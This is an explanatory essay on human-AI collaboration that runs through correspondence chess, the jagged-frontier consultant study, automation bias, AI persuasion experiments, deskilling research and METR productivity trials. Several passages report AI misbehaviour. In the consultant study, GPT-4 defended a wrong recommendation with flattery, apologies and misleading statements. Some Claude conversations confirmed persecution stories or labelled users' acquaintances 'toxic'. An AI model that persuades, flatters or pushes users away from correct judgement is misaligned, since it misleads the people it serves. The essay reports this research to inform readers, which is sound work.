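*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes what Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, used to add to engine analysis. In one game, he reached a position for which a well-known opening book gave only one move, castling. Engines of the time also favoured castling because it leaves White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless, since Black could block the dark squares and hold a draw. He instead played a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines could not look far enough ahead to find the winning endgame, but he could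 reason about what kind of endgame each move would lead to.

In the championship final, which began in 2020, Edwards tried a similar approach against engines that used neural networks. He planned to manoeuvre behind a fixed line of pawns until his opponent had to weaken his own position. After dozens of moves, the plan was half complete. The rest would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw.

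According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, so the 120 games among the other players produced only four wins. Edwards took the title on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, and he says one of the wins came from a clerical error.

Draws have been even more common in later finals. When Uski (2023) opened the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, he counted 55 draws and no wins. Nine wins appeared a month later, after the former champion Aleksandr Dronov had died and, according to his Chessgames profile, his unfinished games had been forfeited. The 34th final was still going on in August 2026. Tani (2026) writes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 per cent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" Nickel (2025) notes in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98 per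 cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn. About twenty years earlier, Nickel himself had beaten an older version of Hydra in a correspondence match with the help of other programs.

Better play leads to more draws even without engines. The Spectator (2022) points out that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, because modern players make far fewer mistakes. Organisers of correspondence chess are now looking for other ways to separate the players. Nickel describes a test of a scoring system in which a win is worth 5–0 and a player who ends a drawn game ahead in material can get 3–1 instead of 2–2. According to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, the rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win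 majority support.

A draw rate near 100 per cent shows that human skill now almost never changes the result, but it doesn't prove that the human contributes nothing. Two teams might both find slightly better moves than their engines would have chosen and still draw, because a small advantage is rarely enough to win.

### Three periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a February 2023 essay from the ACS research group, uses chess to illustrate a general three-stage model of how AI overtakes people. In the essay, "cyborg" means any kind of human-AI team.

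| Period | Who performs best | Examples the essay gave in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | People clearly outperform AI | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams outperform both people and AI alone | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | AI outperforms people, who add little or make the result worse | Chess, go, shogi |

A cyborg period is therefore a time when complementarity holds across a whole field. According to the essay, fields will probably pass through these stages at different times. Some may never reach an AI period, and others may go straight from the human period to the AI period.

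The order could matter a great deal. If AI improves negotiation and coordination before it speeds up AI research, people might agree on limits for AI while they still have time. The reverse order would leave them less time. The essay also argues that even brief cyborg periods may be pivotal, because human-AI teams are more powerful than people were before, and by the AI period it may be too late for people to change course. Chess can't test that argument, because people don't lose control of anything important when an engine wins a tournament.

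Readers disagreed in the comments about whether chess belongs in the last row. One asked for clear evidence that humans no longer contribute, and cited a discussion suggesting that teams still beat engines. Another replied that some of that evidence was old and that the ratings of teams and engines are hard to compare. He guessed that extra hardware could now replace whatever the human adds.

A third suggestion was that chess will enter the AI period when correspondence chess becomes so dull that people stop playing it. That has not happened. Tani reports that entries for the world championship preliminaries rose by 22.78 per cent in 2026, although the number of players in norm tournaments had fallen by about 8 per cent the year before. But people may keep playing because they enjoy it, whether or not they improve on their engines.

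### How to spend $1,000

One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* proposed a more practical test. Suppose you have $1,000 for a project and want the best result. In the human period, you would spend all of it on human labour. In the cyborg period, you would divide it between people and AI, and would still buy some of each if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, you would spend everything on AI, because moving even one dollar to human labour would make the result worse.

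Unlike asking whether a human can ever help, the test accounts for what else the money could buy. A grandmaster might improve one engine move in a thousand, but if the same money spent on computing would improve two, the budget should go to computing. Without the tenfold condition, the result could reflect price rather than ability. If an AI does a job better than any person but costs $5,000, someone with $1,000 may have to hire a person.

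For present correspondence chess, the answer depends on what the money is for. A cheap computer and a free engine are probably enough to avoid losing, but neither a stronger player nor a faster computer seems to help much with winning when nearly every game is a draw. The commenter also admits that someone has to decide what counts as the core of the project. Even in Krakowski and colleagues' engine tournaments, a person had chosen and tuned the engine, so if that work counts, some of the budget would still go to a human.

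### Why not just copy the engine?

Another commenter argued that a human with an engine can't be weaker than the same engine alone, because the human could always play the engine's move. This is true of the team's best possible play, but its actual results depend on how well the human judges when to choose a different move.

That judgement becomes very hard once the engine is much stronger. Someone replying in the same comments imagined a human whose advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases. Suppose a player prefers her own move in 10,000 positions, and it is better in ten of them. If she recognises nine of the ten good moves and rejects 99 per cent of the bad ones, she still plays about 100 bad moves along with the nine good ones. Unless a good move gains at least 11 times as much as a bad one loses, she would have done better to copy the engine every time. If good and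 bad moves mattered equally, she would have to reject all but about one in 1,100 of her bad moves to break even.

In top-level chess, a serious mistake probably matters more than a slight improvement. In a level position, one serious mistake can lose the game to an opponent with a strong engine, while a slight improvement usually still leads to a draw.

Edwards could improve on older engines because he knew of a kind of position that they misjudged. A safer way to intervene is to choose only among moves that the engine scores almost equally, where a wrong choice should do little harm. Edwards says in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that people would be "daft" to accept the top choice arbitrarily in such cases, and he recommends studying how grandmasters have handled similar positions.

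A player who only copies the engine's moves can still make mistakes. One contributor to Uski's thread predicted that if the 33rd final had a single win, it would come from a player miscopying the engine's move. Edwards's win from a clerical error shows that such slips do decide games at this level. And a team that copies every move correctly is only as strong as its engine, so the argument is not a reason to include the human.

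### How far the lesson carries

Chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and an agreed goal, so an engine can take over the choice of moves without anyone telling it what a good result is. Krakowski and colleagues point out that companies often have conflicting goals, negotiate over them and sometimes break the rules. Their past data may also be of little use for predicting the future if conditions keep changing. In such cases, people may still have to decide what counts as success even after an AI has become better than they are at achieving it.

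Some jobs also include parts that AI can't do. Krakowski and colleagues give the example of perfumers, some of whom kept working with data scientists after AI entered the fragrance industry. AI took over some of the problem-solving, but it could not smell a fragrance and predict what emotions it would arouse.

In other respects, chess may make the human position look safer than it is elsewhere. Chess players can go on competing without engines, and people will still watch them. A company usually can't avoid competing with companies that use better AI. Chess was also a good place to learn how to work with an AI, because players got feedback from the result of every game. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review gave people much less feedback. Engines still caught up with centaur players, even though those players had years of it.

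## Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators in a study of consultants

A language model may outdo professionals at one office task and mislead them on another that looks no harder, so they can't safely assume it is better than they are, as a chess player can with a modern engine. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) called this uneven boundary the "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper based on an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. The paper also brought the words "centaur" and "cyborg" into research on office work.

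### The jagged frontier

In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, Mollick (2023), one of the researchers, compares the frontier to an invisible fortress wall. Tasks get harder with distance from the centre, and AI can do those inside the wall. But the wall juts out in some places and folds back in others, so AI may be able to do only one of two equally hard tasks. GPT-4, for example, could write a good sonnet, but its 50-word poems were repeatedly too long or too short because it processed text in chunks that don't match whole words.

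The experiment tested tasks within the AI's abilities and tasks beyond them. It involved 758 consultants, about 7 per cent of the firm's staff below management level, and their results could affect their bonuses. Each consultant first solved a problem without AI so that the researchers could measure their ability. Each then did a different task under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with short training videos and documents on how to prompt it.

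One group of 385 consultants had to develop a new shoe. They answered up to 18 questions, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release, and the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work. The other 373 had to tell the chief executive of a fictional clothing company which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and data. The consultants received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the interview notes that came with it contained details that changed what the numbers meant.

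The published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which appeared in 2026, gives these averages:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand problem: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand problem: time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
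| Brand problem: coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 raised quality by an average of 32 per cent. The 2023 working paper reported a gain of more than 40 per cent, a figure that news coverage from that time often repeats. Footwear design specialists who regraded all 18 answers found gains of 36 to 39 per cent, but when they rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12 to 14 per cent.

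The working paper also reported that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants. Those who scored below average on the first task improved on their own scores by 43 per cent, and those who scored above average improved by 17 per cent. Some of this narrowing would probably have happened without AI, since people who do unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to average on the next.

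On the brand problem, people with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than people without it. If GPT-4 never led anyone from a wrong answer to a right one, then it caused about one in six of the consultants who would have solved the problem alone to get it wrong, and nearly three in ten among those who also received training. If GPT-4 corrected some wrong answers, those shares must be even higher.

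These consultants were less accurate, but their memos were more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. The graders who judged the writing did not know the correct answer. Most chief executives reading such a memo wouldn't know it either, and would trust these consultants more if they judged them by their prose.

Training slightly improved the quality of work on the shoe task, where GPT-4 was good, but people who had received it were less often right about the brands, where GPT-4 was poor. The second difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, learning to use a model more fluently doesn't protect people from its mistakes, and may make those mistakes more likely to reach the final draft.

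### From two groups to three

The working paper presented centaurs and cyborgs as two patterns of successful use. In Mollick's example of centaur work, he chooses the statistical technique for an analysis and the AI makes the graphs. A cyborg might begin a sentence and have the AI finish it. Mollick suggested that consultants who worked in either way could get both kinds of task right. The experiment can't show this for any individual, because each consultant did only one kind of task.

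Randazzo and colleagues examined the question in *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a December 2025 working paper that is also the source of the what/how grid. It studied 244 consultants who had all worked on the brand problem with GPT-4. These are almost certainly the same people as the two GPT-4 groups in the earlier experiment, which had 125 and 119 members, also 244 in total.

The chat platform recorded and time-stamped every prompt and reply. According to Candelon and colleagues, the records contain nearly 5,000 exchanges, or about 20 per person. The researchers also interviewed the consultants afterwards. They then placed each person in the grid. About 60 per cent were cyborgs, 14 per cent centaurs and 27 per cent self-automators. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

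Centaurs mainly used GPT-4 to get general information about the industry or type of problem, to get a method or formula, and to improve text they had already written. The consultant who asked for a growth-rate formula and then did the calculation in Excel is typical. GPT-4 might well have done the arithmetic correctly, but working in Excel meant choosing the figures personally, which is a good opportunity to notice conflicts between the spreadsheet and the interviews.

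Cyborgs used GPT-4 at every step. A cyborg might produce a careful analysis, but much of it would rest on calculations and interpretations from GPT-4.

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 44 per cent of the self-automators submitted GPT-4's answer unchanged. The share of self-automators may be higher in other workplaces than the 27 per cent found in the study. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants in the study were unusually diligent and knew that researchers were watching.

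### Who did best

Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Candelon and colleagues rank the groups without giving their scores, but the results of the original experiment limit how large the differences in accuracy can have been.

If these are the same 244 people, about 159 of them, or 65 per cent, chose the right brand. Only about 34 of the 244 were centaurs. Even if every centaur chose correctly, about 60 per cent of the other 210 consultants must have done so too. The centaurs may also have done only a little better than everyone else.

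With only 34 centaurs, chance could also explain a fairly large lead. If 27 of them were right (79 per cent), the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 63 to 90 per cent, which includes the average for the whole group.

The ranking also leaves out the consultants who had no AI, 84.5 per cent of whom were right. To match them, at least 29 of the 34 centaurs would have had to choose the right brand. So although centaurs were the most accurate group of AI users, AI didn't necessarily make them more accurate. They may have lost less accuracy by using it than the others did. They could still have benefited in other ways, since people with GPT-4 generally finished sooner and wrote better memos.

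The researchers also report differences in what people learned. Centaurs deepened their business knowledge by asking specific questions about it. Cyborgs became better at working with AI, for example at prompting it and judging when to challenge its answers. Self-automators gained neither kind of skill. The accounts differ slightly on cyborgs' business expertise. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained it, while Walsh writes that they gained little.

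These conclusions need more caution than the accuracy results. Both accounts rely on what people did in the chats and said in interviews, and neither mentions a test of skill before and after. The consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of about half an hour on the brand problem, which is long enough to practise something or avoid practising it, but too short to show much about how anyone's skills change over months.

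### When cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work

Many cyborgs checked GPT-4's answers by asking it to review its own reasoning, and some of them ended up convinced of a wrong answer. A companion study looked more closely at 72 consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output on the same problem. Walsh describes GPT-4's responses to them in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*.

After a first challenge, GPT-4's replies tended to contain more statistics and detail supporting the original recommendation. When a consultant pressed further, the replies shifted to apologies, flattery and promises of more effort and transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions produced a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and partnership. One reply apologised for "the confusion" and then said the consultant seemed not to have supplied any financial data.

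This is less surprising given that GPT-4 wrote each reply as a continuation of a conversation that already contained its recommendation, and people who have just recommended something usually go on to defend it. Training on human ratings probably added to this, since raters are likely to prefer a confident, courteous explanation to an admission of doubt. The researchers also attribute the behaviour to training that made the model engaging.

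Shared errors are a problem here too, apart from rhetoric. The same model reviewed the same misleading spreadsheet, so it was likely to repeat the original mistake, and the cyborg could easily take the repetition for confirmation. Going back to the interview notes would have been a much better check because they contained the missing information.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and running separate AI "judges" to criticise the first model's output. The first recommendation follows directly from the problem, but the usefulness of the second depends on whether the judge makes different mistakes from the first model. A judge that receives only the spreadsheet and a summary of the argument may accept the wrong recommendation too.

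If GPT-4 had been right about the brands, a firm defence of its answer would have stopped some consultants from abandoning a correct recommendation. But GPT-4 defended its answer confidently when it was wrong. Because the researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 usually got wrong, the study shows how this firmness can do harm, but not how often it would help.

On his website, Stephen Downes objects that the persuasion study used a model from 2023, and he doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. He adds that a student might also defend her approach against a professor. The model's age is a real limitation. His doubt about the answer is less convincing, because 84.5 per cent of the consultants without AI reached that answer independently. However, they all worked for the firm that helped to write the case, so they may have shared its way of thinking about such problems.

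### Would anyone do better by becoming a centaur?

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard advises managers to require centaur behaviour when errors are costly, and to encourage cyborg behaviour for persuasion and generating ideas. This advice assumes that the way of working caused the difference in results. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to GPT-4 and training. Each consultant chose how to use the model, so centaurs may have been more accurate because they differed from the other consultants to begin with.

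Centaurs may have been right more often because they were more able or experienced, rather than because of how they worked. Among all consultants in the brand experiment, those who had solved the first problem without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second one. Those who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to solve it.

The first of these effects could explain no more than the 11-point difference, even if every centaur had solved the first problem and nobody else had. This limit is rough because one right-or-wrong answer is a crude measure of ability, and a better measure might explain more.

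Caution could matter as well. Centaurs' interviews suggested that they limited their use of GPT-4 partly to avoid relying on it too much, and a cautious person may also read interview notes twice. Telling a less careful colleague to use the AI only for formulas would not necessarily make him reread the notes.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) suggests that these personal differences can be large. People who worked with AI as cyborgs made forecasts at least as accurate as the market benchmark, while those the study calls "automators" and "validators" were much less accurate than the benchmark. The cyborgs differed so sharply from the other AI users in traits such as intellectual humility that the usual statistical model could not estimate how much each trait mattered.

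Several of these traits also predicted accuracy among people who forecast without any AI. Intellectual humility correlated most strongly with forecasting error, at −0.66, while reasoning ability, curiosity and skill at taking other people's perspectives each correlated at about −0.45. The people who became cyborgs might therefore have forecast well by themselves.

Their success also complicates any simple ranking of the modes, because centaurs were the most accurate among the consultants. The two studies may define "cyborg" differently, but the tasks also differ in a way that could explain the result. According to the forecasters' notes, people in cyborg pairs considered what might unexpectedly intervene while the model handled the parts that depended on data. In the consultants' brand problem, the data were misleading.

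To separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the person, researchers have to assign each participant a way of working. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes how Chen and Chan (2024) did this for creative work, comparing a language model used as a "ghostwriter", which produced most of the content, with one used as a "sounding board", which commented on what the person had written. That is close to the difference between a self-automator and a centaur. Creative work has no single correct answer, though, so this kind of comparison can't show which mode is best for avoiding an error like the one in the brand problem.

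The training package was the closest the consulting experiment came to randomly assigning a working style. People who received it spent five minutes less on the brand problem than those who had GPT-4 without the training, and fewer of them answered correctly. This fits the idea that relying more on GPT-4 caused some of the wrong answers, regardless of the kind of person using it. But the training didn't assign anyone to be a centaur or a cyborg, and it may have changed several things at once, including how much people trusted the model.

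Even a perfect experiment on this one problem would not show that centaurs are more accurate in general. The researchers had searched for a task on which GPT-4 would be convincingly wrong, which Mollick says was hard to find. On such a task, almost any habit that keeps the AI away from the main decision will seem to improve accuracy. The consultants also came from a single, highly selective firm, and most were early in their careers.

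A stronger model could reverse the ranking even if people worked the same way. The published paper points out that a new release can move a task inside the frontier. If a newer model read the interview notes correctly and chose the right brand, the self-automators who copied its answer would be right, while a centaur doing her own analysis could still be wrong.

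## How people lose judgement and skill while staying in the loop

The consultants who recommended the wrong brand were in the loop throughout. People can take part in every step of a task and still become less willing or less able to correct the AI. The remedy depends on the cause.

### Accepting output because it is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly because the machine is usually right. It can lead a person to act on a bad recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A translator might keep a wrong dosage that the software suggested, or overlook a missing paragraph because the software flagged nothing.

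Checking an AI's work less is often a reasonable response to experience. Suppose an AI drafts replies to customers and gets one in 100 wrong, and each draft takes three minutes to check. The person checking them spends five hours for each error she finds, and learns from the other 99 drafts that checking is usually unnecessary. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000, each error takes 50 hours to find. She will probably check less, so the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

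Much of the research on this problem comes from aviation and other work with automated equipment. It describes a "lumberjack effect", named because taller trees fall harder. The more of a job a machine takes over, the better people do while it works and the worse they do when it fails. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, note that researchers established such effects only in trained operators doing limited kinds of work. Generative AI can gather information, analyse it, choose an option and specify the action all at once. Nearly a billion people use it without training, on any subject they like. Pak and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the effects become weaker, stronger or different under these conditions.

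Weiss advises people who delegate work to an AI to review at least a sample of its output. This shows roughly how often the AI is wrong, but it won't catch most of the mistakes. If 2 per cent of outputs contain an error, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about two times out of three. A reviewer would need to check about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. It therefore makes sense to check every output where a mistake would do serious harm and sample the rest. Another option is to plant known errors, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The reviewer then has something to find and learns when she has missed it.

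All of this assumes that the reviewer can recognise an error when she looks. Weiss limits his advice to experts for that reason.

### Being persuaded

Some of the consultants did check GPT-4's answer by arguing with GPT-4, but it persuaded them to accept it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive more recent models are compared with expert human persuaders.

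Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with someone who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

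| Persuader | Extra shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters were well placed to succeed. They included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

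The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 without those limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with that partner's share of inaccurate claims.

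In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

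These numbers do not apply directly to joint work. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and people using an AI assistant at work rarely give it that instruction. Little depended on whether the participants reached the right opinion, and many policy questions have no answer they could have looked up. Professionals also usually know more about their own field than the participants knew about policy. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller with participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0).

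The reason for the AI's success probably does apply at work. Assistants often write long replies full of facts without being told to persuade, and GPT-4 produced more statistics when the consultants challenged it. The fading of the effect is also less reassuring at work than in politics, because someone may send a mistaken memo before the effect wears off.

Asking for short answers should help a little. In the experiment, limiting both length and speed cut the AI's effect by about 4 points, but the AI still moved people by nearly 10. Short answers would presumably also make an AI less persuasive when it is right. Checking facts outside the chat, as the consultant study recommends, avoids that drawback.

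### Losing a skill, or never learning it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now highlight suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had begun to use such a system. The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

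*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. If the patients were alike in both periods, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result. He guessed that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Fortune, 2025).

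However, *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the type of patient, the season or some trend unrelated to AI could have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers themselves wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

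A Norwegian trial later found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but their last group of patients included more with symptoms and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as at the start.

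This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Larger polyps may be easier to see, so the trial could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no randomly assigned comparison group. Together, the studies suggest that a large and universal loss of skill is unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

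The Polish doctors may have lost a skill they already had, but someone who starts a job with AI may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

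The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without it, a slightly larger gap. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI that writes code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

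Some ways of using the AI went with much better scores than others:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
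| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The two people in the top row looked much like self-automators until they started asking questions about the code. Those in the last row learned the least, even though they were in constant contact with the AI.

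These groups are tiny and, like the consultants, the programmers chose their own style. The trial gives good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but only weak evidence about which habits prevent the loss. The programmers also took the test immediately after a short task. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because people can use them without thinking through their questions, but they didn't test coding agents.

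Results from outside the laboratory are similarly mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users generally improved more slowly if their practice records showed more of a pattern that might indicate reliance on AI. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite competitions, and some of those who had shifted towards the pattern did better in contests without AI. The study suggests that the competitions select people who use AI to support practice rather than to avoid it. This selection also makes cause and effect hard to separate.

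*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why AI's overall effect on skill is so unclear. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only in small groups over short periods. AI companies have huge numbers of usage records, but these show what people produce with AI, not what they can do without it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

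A teacher or employer can find out whether people are losing skill by testing them without AI from time to time. Software may also help people keep their skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking reduced how much of it they delegated to an AI. Delegating less may lead people to learn more, but it isn't the same as learning more.

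Some lost skills are not worth saving. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. For joint work, a more practical test is whether anyone needs the skill to check the AI or to carry on without it. By that test, programmers need to be able to find errors, but they usually don't need to remember a library's exact commands. Whether doctors need to keep their colonoscopy skills depends partly on how often the AI will be unavailable and how much it misses.

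### Misjudging the benefit

People might accept losing some skill in return for faster work, but they aren't good at judging how much faster they work with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed real tasks on software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

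Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that the study does not fully explain the gap between the programmers' belief and their actual speed. One difficulty is that a programmer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

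METR (2026) did not find the slowdown again in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some people worked on something else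 while an agent ran, which made their time hard to measure.

METR therefore thinks that AI probably sped up programmers by early 2026, but can't say by how much. The finding that people misjudge the benefit has held up better than the finding that AI slows them down. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median answer was that AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both could be true, because someone who spends ten minutes building an interactive chart that would once have taken a day has saved a lot of time on something she might otherwise have skipped.

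Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave estimates of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

Estimates have since become even larger. METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and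 called the staff estimates very weak evidence.

The second number isn't a direct correction of the first, because an employee's productivity and a company's progress are different things. If researchers write code 12 times faster but still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments, the company won't advance 12 times faster. Readers also have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust, because Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

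A team that wants a better estimate can copy the first trial on a small scale by tossing a coin to decide whether AI is allowed on each task, then timing the work. It should list the tasks before tossing the coin and finish the ones where AI isn't allowed, or it will run into the same problem as METR's second trial.

### Conversations that users rate highly

Satisfaction with an AI can be misleading in personal matters too. Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

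In some conversations, the AI confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a user's acquaintance "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users had it write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending the next one. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones, so the findings apply less to programmers than to people asking for personal advice.

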